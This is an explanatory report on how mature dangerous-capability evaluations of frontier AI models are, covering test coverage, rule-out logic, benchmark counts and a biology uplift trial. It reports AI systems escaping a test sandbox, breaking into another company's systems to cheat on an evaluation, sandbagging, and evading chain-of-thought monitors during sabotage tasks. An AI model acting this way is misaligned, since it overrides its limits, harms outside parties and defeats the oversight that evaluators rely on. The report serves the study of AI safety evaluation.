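# How mature are dangerous-capability evaluations? Coverage, reliability and the supply of qualified evaluators

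## What are dangerous-capability evaluations, and what decisions rest on them?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, or the automation of AI research. They apply mainly to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best performance available at the time. Developers run the tests during training and before release, and government institutes and nonprofits run some too.

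*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential statement of the idea, written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. It focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and listed nine capabilities that could contribute to it: offensive cyber skills, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (the ability to escape its developer's control and keep copies of itself running elsewhere).

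The same paper distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure its propensity to use those abilities harmfully when it has the chance. To combine the two, Shevlane and colleagues proposed a cautious rule that treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves. Under that rule, a well-behaved model with the skills to disable a power grid still counts as dangerous, and its developer needs strong controls and strong evidence of good behaviour before releasing it.

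An incident in July 2026 involved both capability and propensity. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had found a way out of their isolated test environment. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Cyber evaluations are built to measure the capability to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities. A high score on the intended tasks would not have predicted the models' propensity to do this unasked to an outside company.

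### One evaluation from start to finish

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how a developer gets from a fear about cyberattacks to a decision about release. DeepMind began with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability would lead to harm. Its staff studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years, including ransomware, state espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure, and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final action on the target. One or two specialists per case estimated what each phase had cost, and the staff estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. This narrowed the general fear to a specific one, that a model might make high-impact attacks much cheaper. One or two specialists per case is a weak basis for a cost estimate, though few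 people have the knowledge to give one.

It would be unsafe to let a model attack a real hospital or power company, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the harmful one. DeepMind's proxies were the security challenges in its "key skills" benchmark, which are set at the level of an experienced professional.

A model's first attempt at such a challenge may fall well short of what it can do, so testers work on elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show its full ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the usual methods: better prompts, different sampling settings, extra training on similar tasks, ways around the safeguards that make a model refuse, and a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and repeated attempts. The institute keeps its practice tasks separate from its scored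 tasks because tuning a harness on the scored ones would inflate the result. It wrote that it still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker might.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the benchmark, but none of the 13 in the second version from end to end. Google DeepMind compared these results with two thresholds. The higher one is a capability threshold, a level at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In cyber, the company sets it where a model gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The lower one is an alert threshold, which warns that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next assessment. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed only the alert threshold, released the model and kept its cyber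 safeguards in place. It later reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's disclosure kept by an outside site, ConductAtlas.

The thresholds can change. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had also reached the capability threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold, although it did better than its predecessor on some biology questions. In between, the company had revised its framework to weigh expected real-world harm more heavily than raw capability. The new standard may well be better, but it means the change in status is not evidence that the newer model is less capable.

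### Rule-out and rule-in evidence

Most of these tests are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. If a harmful act requires a certain skill, failing a good test of that skill is evidence that the model can't carry out the act. Passing shows much less, because the act may require many other things as well. Google DeepMind treats its multiple-choice biology questions this way because they cover knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough on its own. In the cyber example, the score of 0 out of 13 helps to rule the capability out, while the score of 11 out of 12 mostly shows that the older challenges can no longer be used to rule it out.

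A rule-out argument assumes that the tested skill is necessary, with no easy way around it, and that the testers elicited the model's full ability. If either assumption is false, a low score gives false reassurance.

Rule-in evidence requires more demanding tests. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, described it in a 2025 call for proposals as performance strong enough to be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. The organisation expected such evidence to require harder and more relevant tasks, adversarial testing, testing after release and close work with specialists in the field.

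*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how showing that a model is safe takes more work as models improve. If a new model scores below an older one that was safe to release, it is probably safe too. This argument doesn't work for a model that leads the field. The developer can then check whether the model removes bottlenecks, which are skills that specialists think an attacker must have to cause severe harm. If the model may be able to remove every bottleneck, the developer has to simulate large parts of the attack and measure how much the model helps.

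A wide range of evaluation results neither rule out a dangerous capability nor show that a model has it. Google DeepMind classes such results as "cannot rule out" and applies safeguards as a precaution. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on expert advice from more than thirty countries and international organisations.

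### The main forms of test

Question sets are the quickest evaluations. A model answers multiple-choice or open questions on a topic such as virology troubleshooting, and a program or a second model marks the answers. For open questions, specialists write the marking scheme, and the AI Security Institute checks the automatic marks against human ones. The institute warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because exams do not resemble how people use models.

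In agent tasks, the model gets a harness and takes actions over many steps to work through a problem. The usual format in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Scoring is simple, because the model either finds the text or does not.

Simulated networks, called cyber ranges, resemble a real intrusion more closely than single challenges, which each test one skill. The model starts with limited access and must combine many skills to move through several machines and reach a goal. Open Philanthropy wanted this kind of breadth when it asked for cyber benchmarks that cover an entire attack and compare scores with the abilities of particular kinds of attacker.

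Trials with human participants measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already have. Researchers typically give one group the model and the internet, give another group the internet alone, and compare their success. In its biological assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind considered preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial that an outside group, Panoplia Laboratories, had run with novices. The participants had used several models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the trial could inform the decision on Gemini 3 Pro only indirectly. This often happens because trials are slow and models change quickly.

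Red-teaming, in which specialists spend time probing a model for dangerous help, costs more than the automated tests and less than the trials. The AI Security Institute arranged all these methods in tiers. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including the report. If the results are worrying, staff add manual work, and if that also worries them, they move to full red-teaming and possibly a human trial, which can take several weeks. The scheme saves effort, but the institute noted that a false negative in the early tests would prevent the more intensive ones from starting.

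### What the results decide

Formal commitments followed the 2023 paper within months. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, traces the first criteria for unacceptable risk to two 2023 documents, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a framework from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company's *Frontier Safety* page dates that version to May 2024 and lists version 3.1 in April 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies. In each, the developer names capability thresholds in advance and says what it will do when a model reaches one.

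The most visible decision is whether to release a model, but evaluation results rarely lead to a plain yes or no. More often they determine the safeguards: who gets access, which requests the system blocks, and how closely the company watches for misuse. They also affect how heavily a developer guards the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model. Shevlane and colleagues thought that sufficiently bad results should delay a planned training run or pause one under way, and that even internal use, for example as a coding assistant, could need testing first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to make such decisions about particular models.

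In the European Union, the AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers a way to comply. A company that signs the Code commits to identifying severe risks, testing for them, deciding whether they are acceptable and reporting to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code also has a rule on external evaluators. Elsewhere, most such commitments remain voluntary. Bengio and colleagues found that companies and governments rely partly on these evaluations when deciding whether to release a model, and that there is no established way to validate a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before the model is released.

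### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing themselves, and their staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. They also bring in specialist firms and laboratories. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind chose outside groups for their expertise and let them use their own methods, and it reports that their findings agreed with its own. That agreement is some evidence that the company's findings are right, but the company also picked the testers and wrote the account of what they found.

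Government institutes also test models. The UK institute, which says its team began in November 2023, can draw on security information that private testers lack. Nonprofits such as METR run evaluations and build tasks for others. According to Open Philanthropy, the UK institute and its American counterpart used METR's tasks in their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

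### The charge of immaturity

Some of the strongest doubts about these tests come from people who run, fund or rely on them. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described an "evaluation gap" between the tests that existed and the tests that company commitments and government policies already assumed. The report described assessment methods as immature and stated that "even if a model passes current risk evaluations, it can be unsafe."

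In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues keep the term but use it to mean the gap between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. They give several reasons for this gap: many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to, scores predict real use poorly, and no test suite can anticipate every failure. They add that testing has become harder since the first edition because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Some of their evidence is indirect. To show that scores predict real use poorly, they cite a study in which chatbots trained to sound warm made more errors despite similar benchmark scores, and a study of medical answers. Both studies concern reliability in ordinary use, so they apply to weapons or cyberattacks only by analogy.

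The AI Security Institute made a narrower claim in a piece published before February 2025, while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It judged the science "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe, but still thought such evaluations valuable as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses and a check on companies' claims.

Evaluations are meant to trigger commitments such as a pause in training, but Open Philanthropy worried in its call for proposals that current evaluation "isn't mature enough to play this role". It offered grants of roughly $200,000 to $5 million for work on three problems: benchmarks that are too easy or too remote from catastrophic risk, a weak understanding of what scores mean and how they will change, and poor access for outside evaluators.

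These three verdicts are not independent, because Open Philanthropy cites the 2025 report in support and the UK institute provides part of the secretariat for the 2026 edition. They are also general, and a field can be immature for three reasons that call for different remedies: it has no test for a feared capability, its tests give wrong or unstable answers, or too few people can run and check them. The first problem is coverage, which depends on how well existing tests match the threat models. The second is reliability, which covers whether a score reflects real danger, how large its error is, and whether a low score means the capability is absent. The third is the supply of evaluators, which includes their number and skill, and the time, access and independence they have when they examine a developer's claims.

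## Which feared capabilities are tested, and which are not?

Coverage is easiest to check in public benchmarks, because anyone can read the questions. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted almost 200,000 benchmark questions by the capabilities that EU rules tell developers to examine, and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research. But developers also run unpublished tests, some of which cover capabilities missing from the public benchmarks.

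### Counting the questions in public benchmarks

The EU's Code of Practice lists thirteen capabilities and nine propensities that can contribute to severe risks. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills and the control of physical systems. The propensities include hallucination (presenting false information as fact), discriminatory bias and power-seeking. Prandi and colleagues used these 22 categories as labels.

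They listed 23 benchmarks reported in the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and kept five. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, Big Bench Hard has varied reasoning tasks, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ tests for social bias. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. Together, the six benchmarks had 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU.

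Human experts and three language models labelled the same sample of 597 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). It then labelled the whole collection, and a question could receive several labels.

Three propensities dominated the results. The model labelled 104,640 questions as tests of hallucination, 56,249 as tests of bias and 36,258 as tests of unreliable performance. It assigned 31 questions to offensive cyber skills, 17 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons combined, 11 to self-reasoning and 5 to autonomy. Three capabilities had no questions, and neither did two propensities: collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them.

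Prandi and colleagues also estimated how well the questions cover the Code's four systemic risks. The Code does not link specific capabilities to specific risks, so they did so themselves. By their estimate, 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control.

The figure for manipulation is much too high because it includes every question about hallucination or bias. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU exam questions, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Only 642 questions directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception.

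The zeros are easier to believe, because a written exam can hardly show whether a model can copy itself to another server. But the choice of benchmarks explains part of the result. The team left out coding tests, including SWE-bench, which two of the five companies reported. SWE-bench is a set of real software problems, and according to *The Evals Gap*, a 2024 post by the AI evaluator Apollo Research, people often use it as a rough measure of AI research ability. The final six benchmarks also excluded the biosecurity tests listed as SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported, so the count of 17 weapons questions understates even the testing that developers had made public.

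The labels also have weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts had assigned. A sample of 597 would contain few or no examples of the rarest categories, so it can't show how well the model finds them. The model labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. The matching totals suggest that it applied the same group of labels to most of the exam with little regard to each question's content. Those questions make up over half of the 1.7% for weapons risks, so the true figure is probably lower.

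Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations, from METR and Apollo Research among others. They argue that this work can't close the gap they are concerned with, because it isn't part of any standard public account. That is a fair point about accountability, but "zero coverage" is too strong as a description of what the industry tests.

### Assembling benchmarks by risk

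Starting from the risks and then looking for suitable benchmarks gives a fuller picture. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues took this approach in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026). They assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, linked each benchmark to specific harms and each harm to one of the Code's four risks, and tested 18 models.

Each model first answers the original question, but the team excludes this result from the final score because a public question may have been in the model's training data. The model then answers versions with different wording, tone or framing, and a follow-up that asks it to reconsider. Finally, it receives the same request in a fictional workplace scenario with instructions, documents and a conversation history. When the team counted only each model's worst response to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points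 compared with the average.

These scores mostly measure whether a model behaves safely when somebody makes a harmful request. They do not measure how much it could help. Users of the dashboard can bring in capability, but only as a general score from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of model performance. If *s* is the safety score, *c* the general capability score and *w* the weight that the user gives to capability, the result is

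score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*.

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 gets 80 when the weight is 0, about 63 when it is 0.5, and 50 when it is 1. None of these numbers measures whether the model can design a weapon. A model may score well in the weapons category by refusing, but that score doesn't measure what someone could do with a version that no longer refuses.

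Emmerson and colleagues admit that coverage is also uneven. Of the 12,039 responses that both of their model judges marked, 6,605 concerned manipulation and 550 concerned loss of control. These counts are only a rough guide to coverage because they leave out questions marked by a fixed rule. When they checked the model judges against people, they used five responses on loss of control.

Four broad categories can also hide the gaps that Prandi and colleagues found. A dashboard shows a grade for loss of control whether its tests cover deception, power-seeking or self-replication. Readers may not notice these gaps, since only 10 of 21 users surveyed agreed that they understood what the score does not represent.

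### What developers test themselves

Developers' own safety reports fill two of the three empty categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models released that November, Astra and Sol, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the verdicts quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, both models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the lower High threshold in biology and chemistry. Only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore has tests and a threshold for AI research ability, and a publicly released model has crossed that threshold.

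In cybersecurity, OpenAI and its contractors test models on practical attacks as well as exam questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the models on browser flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%. An outside security firm, Irregular, found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. No model succeeded against a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

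OpenAI also tests the ability to evade oversight. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which the model was told to evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The model could sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose, without detection, and sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. According to passages that thezvi quotes, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades this monitoring better in some tests. The tests show what a model can do when instructed, but not how often it would try this unprompted.

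According to the same card, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment, and the institute examined how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This outside work adds most to the coverage of loss of control.

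Other domains get less coverage. Nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and self-replication have no separate heading in the GPT-6.2 capability assessment, though the model's card also contains "additional informational assessments". In 2024, as Apollo Research noted, OpenAI still gave its o1-preview model one rating for persuasion and another for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Chemistry may also get less attention than its place in a heading suggests, because the titles of the tests that decide the rating mention only biology.

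The table combines the benchmark counts with OpenAI's two cards and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro.

| Domain | Questions in the six public benchmarks | Who tests it, and how | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 17 for all four weapon types together | OpenAI has tests for its High and Critical thresholds. Google DeepMind uses knowledge questions and considered an outside laboratory trial | A test of a complete attack, which nobody could run safely |
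| Chemistry | Within the same 17 | OpenAI rates it jointly with biology | A separate rating, and a deciding test with chemistry in its title |
| Nuclear and radiological | Within the same 17 | Google DeepMind includes it in a threshold for all four weapon types | A heading of its own in OpenAI's assessment |
| Cyber | 31 | OpenAI uses recent browser flaws, Irregular looks for unknown ones, and Google DeepMind sets professional-level challenges | A public baseline for the most capable state attackers |
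| AI research | 0 | OpenAI has tests for its High self-improvement threshold | A way to judge research that human evaluators can't follow |
| Manipulation | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception | Emmerson and colleagues test how models respond to harmful requests | A capability threshold at OpenAI |
| Loss of control | Oversight evasion 0, self-replication 0, autonomy 5 | OpenAI tests evasion of monitors. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research test alignment | A heading for self-replication, and evidence from long deployments |

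The table probably makes the industry look better than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that developers adopt model cards and system cards unevenly. If a company publishes neither, outsiders have nothing to put in the third column.

### Gaps inside the covered domains

Even a domain with many tests can lack tests of the conditions in which harm is most likely. For example, most tests examine one model working alone. Several agents can divide a task, pass on what they learn and check one another's work, so a score for one agent may understate what a group could do. OpenAI's agents coordinated in this way when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The GPT-6 Astra card, published less than two months later, describes OpenAI's search for unintended communication between agents and its tests of how the model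 reacted to messages from outside agents. This work covers one route to coordination but does not measure how much more damage a hundred agents could do than one.

Language is another gap. Emmerson and colleagues vary the wording, tone and framing of each request but do not translate it. A model may know less, or refuse less reliably, in a language that is rare in its training data, and an English test would detect neither difference.

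Open-weight models raise a harder problem, because anyone can download and retrain them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test of misuse is reassuring only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. A developer can give evaluators an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further. Once the weights are public, attackers can remove the safety training themselves and train the model on specialist material, which might give it a skill it lacked when the developer tested it. Emmerson and colleagues grade several open-weight models, but only as their developers released them.

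Tests are also short compared with the tasks people now give models. The workplace scenarios in the same pipeline contain at most about 2,600 words. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety score fell from 72 on the original questions to 52 in the scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 86 to 91. If a few pages of context can change scores this much, weeks of accumulated files and messages might change them more.

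To approximate real use more closely, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for the previous model. Less than four weeks after the card appeared, the company added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Coding tasks inside one company are a limited guide to how an agent will behave when it runs continuously for many kinds of user. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system that can learn new skills by itself has no fixed set of capabilities that testers can measure once.

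### Why the gaps persist

Developers and regulators do not share a detailed account of how each harm would occur. Ziosi and colleagues call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the products built around it. They write that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. In 2024, Apollo Research complained that the EU's AI Act based its strictest category on "high impact capabilities" without specifying them, so evaluators had to guess which tests would matter. The Code later named four systemic risks, but researchers still have to decide which tests count as evidence for each, and Emmerson and colleagues concede that reasonable experts could choose differently.

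An evaluator can't judge whether a model would help a state's hackers or weapons scientists without knowing what they can already do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this information is classified and that public sources allow only limited inferences. Government institutes have better access than private testers, but they can't put classified baselines into a public benchmark.

Some tests would themselves be dangerous. One of the flaws that Astra found for Irregular let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. The firm had set out to measure a capability and ended up with something an attacker could use, which it then had to disclose responsibly to the people who could fix it. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch, so testers use only safe stand-ins. Even a list of untested threats could help an attacker. *Declare and Justify*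 (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety claims, except where publication would alert malicious actors to new methods.

Good tests also take a lot of work to build. Apollo Research estimates that a single high-quality suite can occupy a small research team full-time for several months. Running the finished tests may take only about 10% of the total effort, so paying evaluators to run them does little to fill the gaps in coverage. Some of the work is checking that the problems are sound. SWE-bench drew its 2,294 problems from real software projects, but many later proved impossible to solve or too vaguely described, and many skilled engineers had to check the problems by hand to produce a reliable version.

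Finally, evaluators cannot test for a capability that nobody has thought of. Models learn from far more varied material than any person does, and Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that specialists have missed. This example is speculative, as any example of this problem must be. More money and better access would help with the other causes but could only reduce this one.

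### Apollo Research's "evals gap"

Existing tests fall short of those that rigorous safety claims would require. Apollo Research calls this the "evals gap", which resembles the "evaluation gap" in the first *International AI Safety Report*. Company frameworks and laws assumed some tests that did not exist in 2024. Anthropic, for example, was still defining the capability thresholds for one of its stricter levels of safeguards.

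Where tests existed, they covered only a few of the ways harm could occur. People at AI companies, government institutes and universities told Apollo Research that the tests amounted to spot checks, which can find a problem but can't show that a whole domain is safe.

Apollo Research expected the gap to widen because more capable models can do more things, so evaluators need more tests, and those tests are harder to build. A question set that was enough for a chatbot is a poor test of an agent that takes hundreds of actions. Apollo also predicted that scores would eventually affect decisions worth billions of dollars, which would give companies a reason to dispute unwelcome results.

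The evidence for this supposed consensus is informal. Apollo Research says it drew on its own conversations, not structured interviews. It also builds and runs evaluations, so it stands to gain from the extra funding it recommends. Two years later, though, part of its forecast looks right. In 2024 most models were too weak to trigger burdensome safeguards. By November 2026, OpenAI was restricting models above its Critical cyber threshold, and according to Infobae, these restrictions also hindered some legitimate security research.

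Apollo Research thought money, people and time could close the gap. Barnett and Thiergart doubt this because they think evaluators can't learn everything they want to know by observing behaviour, however many tests they run.

### Do warning signs come first?

Thin coverage would matter less if warning signs always appeared before dangerous capabilities did. Many safety frameworks depend on this. Developers look for precursor capabilities, easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to add safeguards or stop when they find them. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work this way. Barnett and Thiergart find the same idea, sometimes called a "safety buffer", in the first version of Anthropic's policy and implicitly in OpenAI's framework.

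Suppose that a precursor first becomes detectable at time *P* and the dangerous capability arrives at time *D*. If evaluators test at intervals of *I*, and safeguards take a further time *S* to put in place, a timely warning is certain only when

*D* − *P* > *I* + *S*.

The plan can fail if the dangerous capability, *D*, follows its supposed precursor, *P*, sooner than expected, before the next round of tests or before the safeguards are ready. More frequent testing helps with this, but not if both capabilities appear together, which could happen when one underlying improvement produces both. It also does not help if *P* was never necessary for *D*, since a model might reach *D* by a route that no human expert would take.

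Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators need accurate forecasts of how training improves a model, and nobody has a long record of making them. There may not be many more generations of models left to build that record on.

Both papers accept that some skills predictably come before others. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Neither paper describes a dangerous capability that arrived before its expected precursor. The papers show that the assumption that precursors arrive first is unproven, but not that it usually fails. The lack of proof matters when a company relies on the assumption to argue that further training is safe.

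Recent cyber results suggest that developers could get little warning. On OpenAI's test with recent browser flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about eleven weeks later, succeeded in 53.5%. A developer that needed several months to install new safeguards would have needed a signal well before the earlier model. Both models had reached the Critical threshold, so the increase between them is not an example of a missed precursor.

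A late warning is less serious for misuse than for loss of control. If tests after training reveal a dangerous skill, the developer can still prevent misuse by withholding the model, provided that nobody steals it. But a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal use, before the final tests. Developers therefore depend on precursors most for loss of control, which is also where public benchmarks are weakest.

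### The case for triage

An incomplete set of tests may still be the right one. In a text that Longterm Wiki reproduces, OpenAI says it tracks capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these five criteria, and OpenAI describes them as areas with mature evaluations. With few specialists and little time before each release, it makes sense to focus on areas where a mistake could kill the most people.

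General ability can stand in for some of the capabilities that remain untested, much as the Frontier Model Forum treats a model that scores below a safe predecessor as probably safe. Prandi and colleagues cite research finding that general capability and scale often explain high scores even on safety benchmarks. This overlap makes those benchmarks less useful as separate measures of safety, but it also means that a general score gives some information about skills nobody has tested directly. Barnett and Thiergart would accept part of this argument. They think testing can in principle assess misuse of existing models, given enough effort and good security, and is worth doing even when its assumptions are unproven.

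The GPT-6.2 results show the limits of general ability as a proxy. OpenAI presents Sol as the lighter model for everyday work, yet it came within three percentage points of Astra on the browser test and reached the same Critical rating for cyber. Only Astra crossed the High threshold for AI self-improvement. thezvi reports that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly compared with the previous model, while cyber performance rose sharply. He suspects that the model may have recognised the tests or held back, so the fall may not be real. A single general score would have predicted neither Sol's cyber rating nor the difference in self-improvement. Such a score may be enough to show that a small model needs little testing, but it can't replace tests of particular skills at the frontier.

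OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable is practical, because a company can't set a useful threshold for something it can't measure. But a grave risk can then stay off the priority list because nobody has built a good test for it, and a risk that is off the list attracts less money for building one. To break this cycle, Prandi and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office could issue calls for new evaluation methods aimed at the specific gaps they found, and that benchmark developers could put autonomy, oversight evasion, self-replication and AI research ahead of refining tests for hallucination and bias.

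## Does a score say whether someone could do harm?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Biology evaluations are meant to show whether a model would help somebody cause an outbreak, but nobody can test that directly, so evaluators have to infer it. They need to know that the model understands the relevant laboratory methods, that a person with little training can get usable instructions from it, that this person can carry out the instructions by hand, and that the completed steps would combine into something dangerous. A written exam measures only the model's knowledge, so evaluators who rely on it must assume the other three.

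### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is one of the more practical exams. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for an AI model called Beam on the 107 of the test's 279 questions that don't require images. Beam ranked among the strongest models on those questions, but its developers cautioned that the result does not apply to the whole test. They also described the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, which is much less than the ability to carry out an attack.

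The missing images matter because some laboratory skills are visual, such as judging whether cells are healthy. But experts posed all 279 questions in expert language, so even a perfect score would not show that a novice could get the same help from the model. A novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice a wrong answer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' success on such exams carries over to the laboratory. Frontier models were already outperforming experts on written tests of protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. The team chose models partly by their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the trial checks fairly directly whether those scores reflect how much a model can help a novice.

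### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates in the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI models before they were assigned to a group. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

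Together, the five tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Participants were told the goal of each task but not the method, and had to choose suitable materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked but could not ask another person for help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

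The main outcome was whether people completed the three tasks at the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. A standard approximation gives the number of people, *n*, that each group needs:

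*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the true success rate without models and *p*₂ the rate with them. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If *p*₁ is 0.066 and *p*₂ is 0.22, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.062 + 0.172) / 0.154², or about 77 people in each group. That is roughly the size of the trial, so it could reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to 22%, but not a much smaller one. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which lowers the detectable rate to about 20%, still three times the rate without models.

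By the team's own calculation, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of a significant result if the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The observed success rate in the model group was 0.79 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher success rate.

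Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a companion survey of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, so the team fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. This let them use partial results from 153 people, which contain more information than nine completions.

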